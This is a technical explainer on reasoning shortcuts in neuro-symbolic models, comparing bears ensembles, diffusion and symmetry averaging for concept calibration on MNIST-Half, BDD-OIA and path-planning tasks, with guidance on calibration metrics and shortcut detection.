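Most of the gain in digit accuracy comes from spreading the probability across the possible readings. A model that reads only the 0s and 1s correctly gets about 43% of the MNIST-Half digits. If it picked evenly among the three possible readings of every other digit, it would get 43 + 57/3 = 62%. On MNIST-Even-Odd, an even choice among six readings would give about 17%, close to the 20% observed. The 71% and 79% on MNIST-Half are higher than an even choice would give. The labels can't explain the difference, because all three maps fit them equally well, so it must come from a bias in the network or the training procedure that happens to favour the right map. There is no reason to expect such a bias to favour the right map on another task.

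### Driving scenes and large maps

On BDD-OIA, diffusion had no clear advantage over bears. Its concept ECE was 0.19, compared with 0.16 for bears and 0.39 for DeepProbLog alone. Its F1 score on the driving actions was 62%, compared with 61% for bears and 64% for DeepProbLog. On the concepts, diffusion and bears both had F1 scores of about 19%.

These figures differ greatly from the original bears results, which put the concept ECE at 0.58 for bears and 0.84 for DeepProbLog. Van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the code that computed the driving metrics, and recalculated the scores from the original runs. In the corrected scores, bears is still better calibrated than plain DeepProbLog, with less than half the error. But they didn't publish corrected scores for the ordinary deep ensemble, so it is unclear how much the reward for disagreement contributes on this task.

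Diffusion has a stronger case on tasks too large for exact computation. In visual path planning, the input is a picture of terrain divided into a grid. The concepts are the travel costs of the cells, each at one of five levels, and the rules are Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the cheapest path from one corner to the opposite one. A 30 × 30 grid has 5⁹⁰⁰ possible combinations of costs. The table shows the share of paths that each method got right:

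| Method | 12 × 12 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|
| I-MLE (predicts costs as continuous numbers) | 97.2% | 93.7% |
| EXAL | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| A-NeSI | 94.6% | 17.1% |
| A-NeSI with reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 67.6% |
| Diffusion | 99.4% | 97.4% |

On the smaller grid, the difference between diffusion and the better A-NeSI variant could be due to chance. On the larger grid, that variant's accuracy had a standard deviation of 37 points across runs, compared with about 1 point for diffusion. Diffusion training was also sometimes unstable there, with accuracy dropping suddenly and then recovering. The best checkpoint was selected using validation data.

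They also tested the addition of two 15-digit numbers, where diffusion got 77% of the sums right, about the same as the best comparable methods. That task has no shortcuts, and they switched off the network's dependence on earlier values because the digits are independent. Neither test measured concept calibration, so the evidence so far that diffusion scales comes from different tasks than the evidence that it makes models aware of shortcuts.

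### Averaging a trained model over symmetries

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf propose a simpler method in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*. Suppose the rules treat "red light" and "pedestrian" alike, so that swapping them never changes a label. Then the labels can't have caused a trained model to favor one over the other. The method removes this bias by averaging the model's output with a copy of that output in which the two concepts are swapped.

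More generally, let G be the set of all invertible relabellings g of concept combinations that leave every label unchanged:

β(g(c)) = β(c) for every combination c.

Invertible means that no two combinations become the same one, so g⁻¹ can undo g. Undoing a relabelling in G or applying two in a row gives another member of G, which makes G a group in the mathematical sense. The averaged model is

p̄(c | input) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹(c) | input), summed over all g in G,

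where |G| is the number of relabellings.

In the paper's main test, the input is one handwritten digit from 0 to 5. The label is 0 for the digit 0, 1 for the digits 1 and 2, and 2 for the digits 3, 4 and 5. The rules allow any reordering of 1 and 2 among themselves and of 3, 4 and 5 among themselves, so G has 2 × 6 = 12 members. Suppose that the image shows a 4 and the trained model is fairly sure that it is a 3:

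| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| After averaging | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.323 |

Over the 12 relabellings, "3", "4" and "5" each receive the probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.01 equally often, so each ends up with the average, 0.97/3 ≈ 0.323. A program can add up the probabilities in each set of interchangeable combinations and divide the total equally among them, without going through all the relabellings.

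The probability of label 2 is 0.97 both before and after. To see why averaging never changes a label's probability, let F be the set of all combinations that yield some label y. A relabelling in G can't move a combination out of F, since that would change its label, and it can't merge two combinations, since it is invertible. It therefore only reorders F. After averaging, the probability of y is

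Σ p̄(c) = (1/|G|) Σ Σ p(g⁻¹(c)),

where the inner sum runs over the combinations in F and the outer sum over G. As c runs through F, g⁻¹(c) also runs through F, hitting each member once. Every inner sum is therefore the original probability of y. The average of |G| copies of that number is the number itself, so label accuracy stays exactly the same.

Averaging also gets around the independence assumption. If a factorised XOR model is certain of (0,1), the relabelling that flips both digits turns its answer into (1,0), and the average is an even split between the two. The relabelled copies act as an ensemble made from a single trained network. In the driving example, the average is the same whichever of the four compatible maps the model learned. If the model outputs "red light" with certainty, its relabelled copy outputs "pedestrian", and each concept gets a probability of 1/2.

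This also means that averaging discards the extractor's preferences whether they came from evidence or from a random seed. If someone has labelled a few hundred pedestrians and the extractor has learned to recognise them, averaging over the exchange of "pedestrian" and "red light" would erase that knowledge, so the developer has to leave that exchange out of G.

### The comparison on one digit

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained 20 small networks on the six-digit task and measured calibration separately for the identifiable digit, 0, and for the five confusable ones. They also ran the uniform-target loss, which van Krieken and colleagues had used on XOR, along with diffusion and bears:

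| Method | Models | Training epochs | Label accuracy | ECE, digit 0 | ECE, digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| Symmetry averaging | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Uniform-target loss | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Diffusion, longer training | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| Bears | 5 | 20 in total | 99.7% | 0.007 | 0.102 |

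Averaging used the same 20 networks as the base model, so the drop from 0.588 to 0.013 comes entirely from averaging. Diffusion came close to 0.013 after ten times as much training, using the best of 21 configurations.

The ranking is weaker evidence about the other methods than it seems. Averaging received the correct group, which in this task is almost the same as receiving the answer. The uniform-target loss also received the sets of digits to spread its probability over, while diffusion and bears used the rules only to compute the label's probability. The bears row comes from the variant whose reward for disagreement has no upper bound, not from the original method. The diffusion model is also a reimplementation, although computing the label term exactly should, if anything, have helped it.

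The task is also tiny. With a single digit, there is only one concept to predict, so the independence assumption does no harm and diffusion has only one value to fill in. The comparison therefore doesn't test what it was designed for.

The scoring also favors averaging. Averaging produces exact ties, and the authors count a three-way tie as one third correct. A trained model that outputs 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gets full credit or none, depending on whether its top answer is right. Small leanings in the same wrong direction can therefore add up to a noticeable calibration error, even though every method except the base model spread its probability nearly as widely as it should. These methods' average entropy on the confusable digits was within about 0.03 of the ideal 0.94.

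### What happens with the wrong group

Since everything depends on G, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf repeated the averaging on the same 20 networks with groups that were too small, too large or simply wrong:

| Digits that may change places | Label accuracy | ECE, digit 0 | ECE, digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| 1, 2 and separately 3, 4, 5 (correct) | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
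| Only 1, 2 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 0.379 |
| Only 3, 4, 5 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.216 |
| 0, 1, 2 and separately 3, 4, 5 | 83.5% | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| All six | 47.8% | 0.101 | 0.022 |
| Only 0, 3 | 84.2% | 0.003 | 0.537 |

A group that is too small does no damage but corrects only some of the overconfidence. Exchanging only 1 and 2 reduced the calibration error on those two digits from 0.492 to 0.005, but the other three digits stayed as overconfident as before.

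A group that is too large changes the predicted labels. If 0, 1 and 2 can all be swapped with one another, an image of a 0 gets a probability of about 1/3 for each of them. Two of these digits lead to label 1, so the model predicts label 1 for nearly every 0. About a sixth of the test images show a 0, which matches the fall in label accuracy. If all six digits can be swapped, label 2 always gets half the probability, and the model is right only when the image shows a 3, 4 or 5.

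Calibration error on the confusable digits doesn't reveal this mistake. It was 0.009 with the group that merged 0 into the wrong set, lower than with the correct group. A model that assigns equal probability to three readings and is right a third of the time is well calibrated, even if it should have been certain. The authors recommend checking label accuracy on validation data instead, which requires no concept labels. A correct group leaves this accuracy exactly unchanged, so any drop means the group contains a relabelling that doesn't belong.

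However, it can't detect a group that is too small, and on tasks with several concepts it can also miss a group that is too large.

### Why averaging does nothing on MNIST-Half

MNIST-Half shows both the limit of the method and the gap in the check. Each of its two shortcuts reads two different digits as the same digit, so it has no inverse and cannot belong to a group. The only invertible relabelling of single digits that keeps all four training sums right is the identity, so G has one member and the formula returns the trained model unchanged. A DeepProbLog model with a concept ECE of 0.69 would keep that ECE.

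Relabeling whole pairs of digits instead would make the model unsure even about the digits in 0 + 1. Reordering the pairs that add up to the same number leaves every label unchanged, so these reorderings do form a group. But averaging over them spreads the probability evenly over all pairs consistent with the label, which is too wide a target for a shared network. Validation accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because every label keeps its probability.

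MNIST-Even-Odd poses another problem. Besides the identity, only one invertible map keeps all its training sums right. It exchanges 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, so 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1, which is still 6. But if the trained model has learned a shortcut that reads both the 0 and the 6 as 3, the exchange turns 3 + 3 = 6 into 8 + 8 = 16, and averaging would move half the probability to a wrong sum. A relabelling therefore has to preserve the label of every combination the model might predict, not only the true combinations in the training data. In this case, the error would lower validation accuracy.

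Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf describe a confusion set as exactly the combinations that the relabellings can reach from the true one. That holds for their one-digit task, XOR and the driving example, but not for either of these addition tasks. Developers can test this before relying on the method by finding the confusion sets with a solver and the symmetries of the rules with a tool such as nauty, which searches for symmetries of graphs. If the relabellings reach every member of each confusion set and nothing else, averaging spreads probability evenly over the right combinations whenever the model is certain of the label.

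### Choosing between an ensemble, diffusion and averaging

When the symmetries match the confusion sets, there is little reason to use anything but averaging. It needs no retraining, so it works on a model already in use, and it takes only one pass through the network plus some addition. Most of the work is the analysis beforehand. The paper's experiments cover only groups small enough to list in full, so a task with many interchangeable objects would need a program that works directly with the sets of interchangeable combinations.

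Symmetries that cover only part of the confusion sets are still useful, because averaging works on any distribution over concept combinations, including the output of an ensemble or a diffusion model. Someone who knows that two concepts are interchangeable could train a bears ensemble to find the other ambiguities, then average its output with and without those two concepts swapped, without risking label accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, although Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf suggest a similar hybrid for future work.

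Without usable symmetries, the choice is between bears and diffusion, and a single diffusion model doesn't necessarily take less compute than a bears ensemble. In the one-digit comparison, five bears members took 20 epochs in total, while diffusion needed 40 epochs and a search over configurations to reach its best result. Van Krieken and colleagues recommend tuning at least the learning rate and the weights of the entropy and concept terms, and their own searches tried 30 or more settings per task. Diffusion also needs more computation for prediction. With 21 concepts and 1,000 samples, it runs its concept network 21,000 times for each dashcam image, while a 20-member ensemble needs 20 runs. Those runs are small and a graphics card can process many at once, but the difference matters in a car that has to decide within a fraction of a second.

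Diffusion is worth using despite this drawback if developers can list the combinations behind each label, since it was far better calibrated than bears on both digit tasks where it could use them. It is also the better candidate if the task is too large for exact computation and its labels have many parts, as in path planning. Developers would have to check its calibration on such tasks themselves, because no one has reported it at that scale.

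For a team that already has a working DeepProbLog model of driving scenes, bears is easier to start with because it keeps the existing extractor and rules. On the corrected BDD-OIA scores, bears was slightly better calibrated than diffusion, but its F1 on the driving actions was about one point lower.

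## Measuring whether concept confidence is calibrated

Bears, diffusion and symmetry averaging are all meant to make a model's confidence in its concepts match how well the training data determine them. To check this, evaluators compare the model's concept predictions with the true concepts on a test set. They can use several metrics, but with most of them a bad model can score well or a good one poorly.

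### What to compute

For a single concept j, Marconato and colleagues compute ECE(j), the expected calibration error from the first section, on the model's predictions for that concept. The groups of predictions with similar confidence are called bins. If a task has k separate concepts, such as the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, they average the results:

mean ECE = (1/k) Σ ECE(j), summed over the k concepts.

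If one network reads several objects, such as both digits of a sum, they put all its predictions into one list and compute a single ECE. This mixes digits that can be identified from the training data with digits that cannot. Suppose only 0 and 1 are identifiable, and a fully confident model reads them correctly but reads every other digit wrongly. Its ECE is 0 on the identifiable digits and 1 on the rest, so the pooled ECE equals the share of unidentifiable digits in the test set. Adding images of 0s to the test set would lower the pooled ECE without changing the model.

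Concept ECE requires a test set with concept labels, even if training used none. Benchmarks such as MNIST-Half and BDD-OIA include these labels, but developers using their own data have to annotate a sample. They can't rely on the calibration of the final answers instead, because it was nearly perfect for the models that misread most of the MNIST-Half digits. Yet according to *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers typically evaluate uncertainty methods on final predictions.

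Entropy needs no concept labels. For each possible answer c, Marconato and colleagues use the one-vs-all entropy, which treats "is it a c?" as a yes-or-no question:

The mean entropy of a model's predictions for a binary concept c over N test inputs x is H(c) = −(1/N) Σ [p(c | x) ln p(c | x) + (1 − p(c | x)) ln(1 − p(c | x))], where p(c | x) is the probability the model assigns to c given x and the sum is over the test inputs.

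This number is easy to misread because it averages over all images, whatever they show. If the four kinds of training pair in MNIST-Half are equally common, an ideal model that spreads its probability evenly over the three compatible maps has these values:

| Answer | "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-all entropy | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The "4" scores lower than the "3" only because fewer images could be read as a 4. A model that gives each of the five digits a probability of 1/5 for every image would score 0.50 on all five answers, so a higher value isn't necessarily better. If concept labels are available, averaging the ordinary entropy over the images of each true digit gives a clearer measure. These averages can be compared with the targets worked out earlier, which are 0 for the digits 0 and 1 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the other digits.

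### Scoring ties

The ideal model has no single top answer for an image of a 2, because it gives "2", "3" and "4" a probability of 1/3 each. Standard evaluation code still picks one, often the first in the list, so the order of the digits alone creates a gap between accuracy and confidence. If the code picks the first, it answers "2" for every 2, which is always right and leaves a gap of 2/3. For a 3, the tied answers are "1", "2" and "3", so it answers "1", which is always wrong and leaves a gap of 1/3. For a 4, it answers "2", which also leaves a gap of 1/3. If the evaluator pools these digits and the pairs 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 are equally common, half the answers are right and the gap is 1/6.

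*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* avoids this by counting a tie among k answers as 1/k correct if the true answer is one of them. The ideal model then has an accuracy and a confidence of 1/3, so its calibration error is zero. In the paper's one-digit task, the ideal confidence on the five confusable digits is about 0.40. After long training, the diffusion model had a confidence of 0.421 and a tie-adjusted accuracy of 0.407. These two figures are more informative than the gap between them because they also show that the model spread its probability about as widely as it should.

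As the previous section noted, the rule doesn't help trained networks whose top answers are only nearly tied. An evaluator could treat answers within a small margin of the top one as tied, but should state the margin and use it for every method compared.

### What calibration means for an open concept

The tie rule also affects what the error measures. Suppose there were three versions of MNIST-Half with the same images and sums, but a different compatible map gave the digits' true meaning in each. For an image that we call a 2, the right answer would be "2" in one version, "3" in another and "4" in the last, so a confidence of 1/3 in each answer is calibrated on average over the three versions. But a real test set comes from only one version, in which every image of a 2 shows a 2. The model's answer "2" would therefore be right for all of these images, not a third of them, however large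 the test set.

The tie rule fills this gap by assuming the model has no error whenever the truth is among the tied answers, so it can't show whether the tie includes too many answers.

Stricter definitions of calibration don't make this allowance. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls a model calibrated if, among inputs given the same probability distribution, the true values follow that distribution. The ideal MNIST-Half model fails this test. It gives 2s and 4s the same distribution, 1/3 each for "2", "3" and "4". If the pairs 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 are equally common, 2/3 of these images show a 2, 1/3 a 4 and none a 3. Images of a 3 get 1/3 each for "1", "2" and "3", although the true value is always 3. Adding up the absolute differences gives an average error of 0.83 on the open digits, on a scale from 0 to 2. A confident model would have an error of 2 if it had learned either shortcut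 and 0 if it had learned the identity by luck.

By this measure, the aware model is better than an unlucky model and worse than a lucky one, which seems fair. But an evaluator who expected an aware model to score 0 would wrongly reject it. Developers could reduce the error by correcting the model's probabilities with the test set's concept labels, but this would be concept supervision, and the reduced error wouldn't measure how well the model had been trained without it.

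The Brier score is also useful because it needs no rule for ties. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true value and 0 for the others. For each open digit, the ideal model scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.67. A confident model scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, or 1.33 on average over the three maps. As *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) explains, the score combines calibration with refinement, which is how well the predictions tell different cases apart, so it does not measure calibration alone.

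Calibration can also depend on the mix of test images. The aware driving model in the first section, whose confidence was 1/2, had an ECE of 0 on a test set with equal numbers of red lights and pedestrians. If the set had 80 red lights and 20 pedestrians, breaking every tie in favour of "red light" would give an accuracy of 0.8 and an ECE of 0.3. Evaluators should therefore report how often each concept occurs in the test set.

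### How binning distorts the error

Wide bins can hide errors. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), a model predicts an event with probability 1/4 half of the time and 3/4 the other half, but the event's true probability is always 1/2. Every prediction is off by 1/4. But with a single bin, the average prediction and the frequency of the event are both 1/2, so the ECE is 0.

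Narrow bins contain few predictions, so their accuracy differs from their confidence by chance. Because ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 independent predictions with confidence close to 1/2, the expected ECE is about 0.04 with one bin and about 0.08 if the predictions are spread evenly over four.

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes two competing errors in binned expected calibration error (ECE). It proves that binning can only reduce the apparent calibration error, while Berta and colleagues write that binned ECE tends to overestimate the true error. These claims are compatible because the proof applies to unlimited data, whereas the overestimate comes from limited samples.

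*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test examples. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data would justify twice as many bins. This matters for shortcut benchmarks because they can be small. The MNIST-Half test set has 840 digits in 420 familiar pairs, and an evaluator has to separate the identifiable digits from the open ones before binning them.

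The ECE of aware models can also depend on the number of bins, because their confidences cluster around a few values, such as 1/3, 1/2 and 1. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) studied a similar case, a language model that nearly always gave its confidence as one of a few round numbers. Its ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because many predictions lay close to a bin boundary. Dividing the range into 10 or 20 equal bins puts a boundary at 1/2, and dividing it into 15 puts one at 1/3. Confidences of 0.332 and 0.334 would therefore share a bin with 10 bins but not with 15. An evaluator can check for this effect by computing ECE with several numbers of bins.

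Some measures don't use bins. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) measures concept calibration in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then derive the label from them. It replaces ECE with ECCE, which tracks the cumulative difference between outcomes and confidence as confidence increases. The variant it uses reports the full range of that running total. Tied predictions have no natural order, so for an aware model an evaluator should add each group of ties to the total in one step.

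V-ECE fits a function on one part of the test data to correct the model's confidence, then measures how much the correction helps on the rest. On average, the estimate can't exceed the true error, so it avoids the upward bias of binned ECE. In tests where the true error was known, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for yes-or-no outcomes. For an aware model, the suitable outcome is whether the top answer is right, because V-ECE's version for whole distributions has the problem with open concepts described above.

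The same method can separate overconfidence from underconfidence, which ordinary ECE doesn't do. The distinction matters because a model that is overconfident in a shortcut needs more uncertainty, while one that is underconfident about an identifiable digit needs less.

### Good scores from a model that has learned nothing

A model can have a low concept ECE and high entropy without having learned anything. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf show this with a parity version of the XOR task. The concepts are whether each of two handwritten digits is odd or even, and the label is 1 if exactly one digit is odd. As in XOR, swapping odd and even throughout leaves every label unchanged.

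They trained a factorised network from 20 random seeds. With ordinary training, 55% of the runs learned the exchanged meanings, and the average confidence was 0.98. The concept ECE was 0.539. They then compared two ways of making the network aware, symmetry averaging and the uniform-target loss:

| Method | Concept ECE | Entropy per concept | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry averaging | 0.013 | 0.693 | 97.0% |
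| Uniform-target loss | 0.016 | 0.693 | 50.1% |

With the uniform-target loss, the factorised network collapsed as it had on XOR, giving every digit a probability of almost exactly 1/2 of being odd. About half the digits are odd, so these probabilities are well calibrated, and their entropy is as high as it can be. The two models' ECEs differ by far too little to tell them apart, given standard deviations across seeds of 0.024 and 0.012, and only label accuracy shows which one has collapsed.

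Looking at one concept at a time hides the difference between an ideal aware model and a collapsed one because it ignores how the concepts depend on each other. For one odd and one even digit, the entropy of the pair is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the ideal aware model, which allows two combinations, and 1.39 for the collapsed model, which allows all four. An evaluator can therefore detect the collapse from the entropy of whole combinations, but only by comparing it with the target, because a preference for higher entropy would favor the collapsed model.

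Failed runs can also make a method look better calibrated on average than it is when it works. After five epochs of training, 12 of the 20 diffusion models had not learned the parity task and had a label accuracy of about 50%. These 12 were well calibrated only because they spread their probability evenly. The eight that had learned the task had a concept ECE of 0.140. With 100 epochs, the average label accuracy rose to 93.6%, but two runs still failed, which implies an accuracy of about 98% for the other 18.

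A model can also get a good calibration score on a rare concept without looking at the image. If 3% of dashcam images show a cyclist, a model that always gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.03 is perfectly calibrated. It never detects a cyclist, so its F1 score for cyclists is 0. Evaluations on unbalanced data such as BDD-OIA therefore need to report F1 as well as calibration.

### The minimum report

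An evaluator should report at least the following figures together:

- label accuracy, and how much probability the model gives the correct label
- accuracy and ECE on identifiable concepts
- ECE on confusable concepts, with the rule for ties
- entropy on confusable concepts, next to its target value
- the spread of all these figures over random seeds
- the same figures on combinations of concepts that did not occur in training.

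Five imaginary models of MNIST-Half show why the figures for a single run have to appear together. The calculations assume that the four kinds of training pair are equally common and use the fractional rule for ties:

| Model | Label accuracy | Average probability of correct label | Accuracy on 0 and 1 | ECE on 0 and 1 | ECE on 2, 3 and 4 | Entropy on 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, learned the identity | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
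| Certain, learned Shortcut A | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even mixture of the three maps | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Same digit probabilities, drawn independently | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Even split over all five digits | 0% | 0.10 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |

The even mixture is the target. It differs from the lucky first model only in entropy, and from the independent version only in the probability of the correct label. The independent model gives the correct sum of 2 and 3 a probability of only 1/3, but every other sum gets less, so its top answer is still right. Label accuracy would therefore miss this failure, although it detected the collapsed model's failure on the parity task.

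The last model shows why ECE on identifiable concepts should be reported with accuracy. A milder version of this failure occurred when Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf averaged over a group that wrongly treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2. Accuracy on images of 0 fell from 99.7% to 37.3%, while the ECE on those images only rose to 0.055.

Identifiable and confusable concepts also need separate calibration scores because a method can improve one at the expense of the other. In the same one-digit task, bears with a strong reward for disagreement lowered the ECE on the confusable digits from 0.588 to 0.185, but raised it on the identifiable digit from 0.002 to 0.656. Label accuracy fell to 67.8%. The entropy of bears on the confusable digits was 1.65, well above the target of 0.94.

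The spread over seeds can matter more than the average. On the parity task, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf built two ordinary ensembles of ten networks each. One had an ECE of 0.589 and the other 0.005. The second did well only because its ten seeds happened to split evenly between the two meanings. The average of about 0.30 describes neither ensemble, so publishing the result of each run is better.

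Testing a model on new combinations of concepts shows whether its uncertainty carries over when the concepts are reused. In MNIST-Half, the three compatible maps give the sum of a 1 and a 3 as 4, 3 and 2, so an aware model should assign each of these sums a probability of 1/3. For 1 + 1, which is also missing from training, all three maps give 2, so the model should be certain. An evaluator should score these two kinds of pair separately, because a model that becomes less confident on all unfamiliar pairs would do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

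## Finding shortcuts when no concept labels exist

Without concept labels, a developer can't measure calibration error, but can still find many of the concepts whose meaning training didn't determine. This requires only the inputs, their labels, the rules and an ensemble trained to be uncertain about concepts that may be shortcuts. If two members of the ensemble predict the labels equally well but disagree about a concept, the labels can't have determined its meaning.

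### Why the labels give no warning

Members that follow different compatible maps have the same label accuracy and calibration on familiar data, so a validation set from the same source can't distinguish them. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes an extreme case from MNIST-Even-Odd where a network reads every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2 and never learns to read digits. This is only possible if the network takes the whole pair as input, because one that reads each digit separately would get 4 + 8 wrong. Longer training doesn't help, because the shortcut already has the best possible training loss.

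A drop in label accuracy on combinations missing from training can reveal a shortcut. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog's accuracy fell from 98% on digit pairs seen in training to 6% on new ones. A developer with labelled examples from a new setting should run this test. However, a drop doesn't show which concept is wrong, and rain or a different camera could also cause it.

### The procedure

1. Check each member's label accuracy separately on held-out data, and set aside any member that does clearly worse than the others.
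2. Run the remaining members on unlabelled inputs and record the probability that each member gives to each concept.
3. For each input and concept, compute the entropy of the members' average prediction and subtract the average of their individual entropies. The difference is their disagreement.
4. Rank the concepts by disagreement, averaged over the inputs on which at least one member predicts the concept.
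5. Compare the ranking with the concepts that the rules and data leave open.
6. Investigate any mismatch and decide which concepts to withhold.

Step 3 distinguishes between two situations with the same total entropy. Suppose three of five members give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02 and the other two give it 0.98. The average probability is 0.40, which has an entropy of 0.67. The members' own entropies average 0.10, so the disagreement is about 0.58. If all five members instead give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.40 on a blurred image, the total entropy is again 0.67 but the disagreement is zero.

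The choice of inputs in step 4 matters for rare concepts. If 3% of images show a cyclist and the members disagree only about those, the average over all images is at most 0.03 × 0.69 ≈ 0.02, so "cyclist" would look as safe as an identifiable concept.

The ranking is useful for deciding which concepts to inspect first, but it doesn't measure how ambiguous each one is. Whether five ensemble members split four to one or three to two may depend only on their random seeds. One accurate member that consistently disagrees with the others is enough to show that a concept is ambiguous.

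Step 3 works best when each ensemble member is confident on its own. A single diffusion model has no members to compare, so it provides only total entropy. The bears ensemble for BDD-OIA has a similar problem, because its training strongly rewarded members for their own uncertainty. In both cases, the developer has to rank concepts by total entropy and rely more on the comparison with the rules.

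### Entropy by digit on MNIST-Half

Marconato and colleagues plotted the entropy of each possible answer on MNIST-Half, a calculation that needs no digit labels. With bears, the entropy was high for "1", "2", "3" and "4" and low for "0". The pattern was similar for all three neuro-symbolic systems, on both familiar and new pairs. The plain systems and the competing methods were largely overconfident about digits 1 to 4.

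A developer who relied on this plot would distrust "1", although its entropy is above zero only because one of the shortcuts reads a 3 as "1". The highest probability an answer reaches on any image is more informative. In an even mixture of the three compatible maps, "0" and "1" each reach a probability of 1 on some images, while "2", "3" and "4" never exceed 1/3. The developer can therefore trust a "1" whenever the ensemble is certain of it. On real data, a high percentile is safer than the maximum, which could come from a single unusual image.

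For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues report calibration errors but no entropies for individual concepts, so it is unclear how well such a ranking would work on driving scenes.

### Comparing the ranking with the rules

Where a solver can find the open concepts, the comparison has four possible outcomes:

| | Members disagree | Members agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver finds the concept open** | Shortcut confirmed: distrust the concept | Missed shortcut: distrust the concept anyway |
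| **Solver finds it determined** | Possible false alarm: investigate | Trust the concept if the rules are right |

This comparison needs the unrestricted search, because a developer using the one-to-one search would dismiss real disagreement about the digits 2, 3 and 4 on MNIST-Half as a false alarm. Even the unrestricted search misses shortcuts that depend on context, so disagreement about a supposedly determined concept may be real and is worth investigating.

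When a task is too large for a solver, its rules may still show which concepts are interchangeable. In BDD-OIA, a car may turn left if there is a left lane, a green light for turning left or traffic to follow on the left. It may not turn left if the left lane is missing, blocked by an obstacle or marked off by a solid line. Swapping "obstacle" and "solid line" does not change any label, so an ensemble that is certain about both concepts has missed a shortcut.

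If the symmetries of the rules match the confusion sets, the developer can also count how many combinations are interchangeable with the one predicted. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* proposes this count as a score for each input. In its one-digit task, the score is 1 for the digit 0, 2 for the digits 1 and 2, and 3 for the digits 3, 4 and 5. The score doesn't depend on whether the members of an ensemble disagree.

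### When all members learn the same shortcut

If a run is equally likely to learn either of two meanings for a concept, the chance that n independent runs all learn the same one is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ, because they could agree on either meaning. That is about 6% for five runs and 0.2% for ten.

In practice, one meaning is often easier to learn than the other. If each run learns the more common meaning with probability q, the chance that all runs agree is qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ:

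| Probability of the more common meaning | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% | less than 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The MNIST-Half results show that systems can be much more likely to learn some compatible maps than others. Three plain systems, each trained with five seeds, classified about 43% of the digits correctly with almost no variation, so none of these 15 runs can have learned the identity map. If all three compatible maps were equally likely, the chance of this would be (2/3)¹⁵, or about 0.2%.

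One plausible reason is that an untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image. Two equal digits sum to 6 only if both are 3, and one of the shortcuts maps both 2 and 4 to 3. Early training would therefore favour that shortcut over the identity.

The members of the ordinary deep ensembles on MNIST-Half probably shared a shortcut. With Logic Tensor Networks, an ensemble of five had a concept ECE of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for a single model. Any two of the three compatible maps disagree on every open digit, and about 57% of the digits are open. If one of five fully confident members had followed a different map from the rest, confidence on the open digits would have dropped to 0.8 or less, lowering the ECE by at least 0.11.

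The parity task from the previous section may look like another case, because its ordinary ensembles had such different errors. But Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report that 55% of the 20 networks, or 11, learned the wrong meaning, and that one group of ten was evenly split. The other group must therefore have split six to four:

| Ensemble | Members with wrong and right meaning | Concept ECE | Entropy if every member is certain |
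|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members | 6 and 4 | 0.589 | 0.67 |
| Ten other members | 5 and 5 | 0.005 | 0.69 |
| All twenty | 11 and 9 | 0.532 | 0.69 |

The maximum entropy is 0.69, so none of these ensembles missed the shortcut. Two had a large ECE because a small majority of their members learned the wrong meaning. When the members split six to four, the averaged prediction assigns the wrong meaning a confidence of 0.6 and is almost always wrong, so the ECE is close to 0.6. An ensemble can therefore be badly calibrated and still show clearly which concepts are ambiguous.

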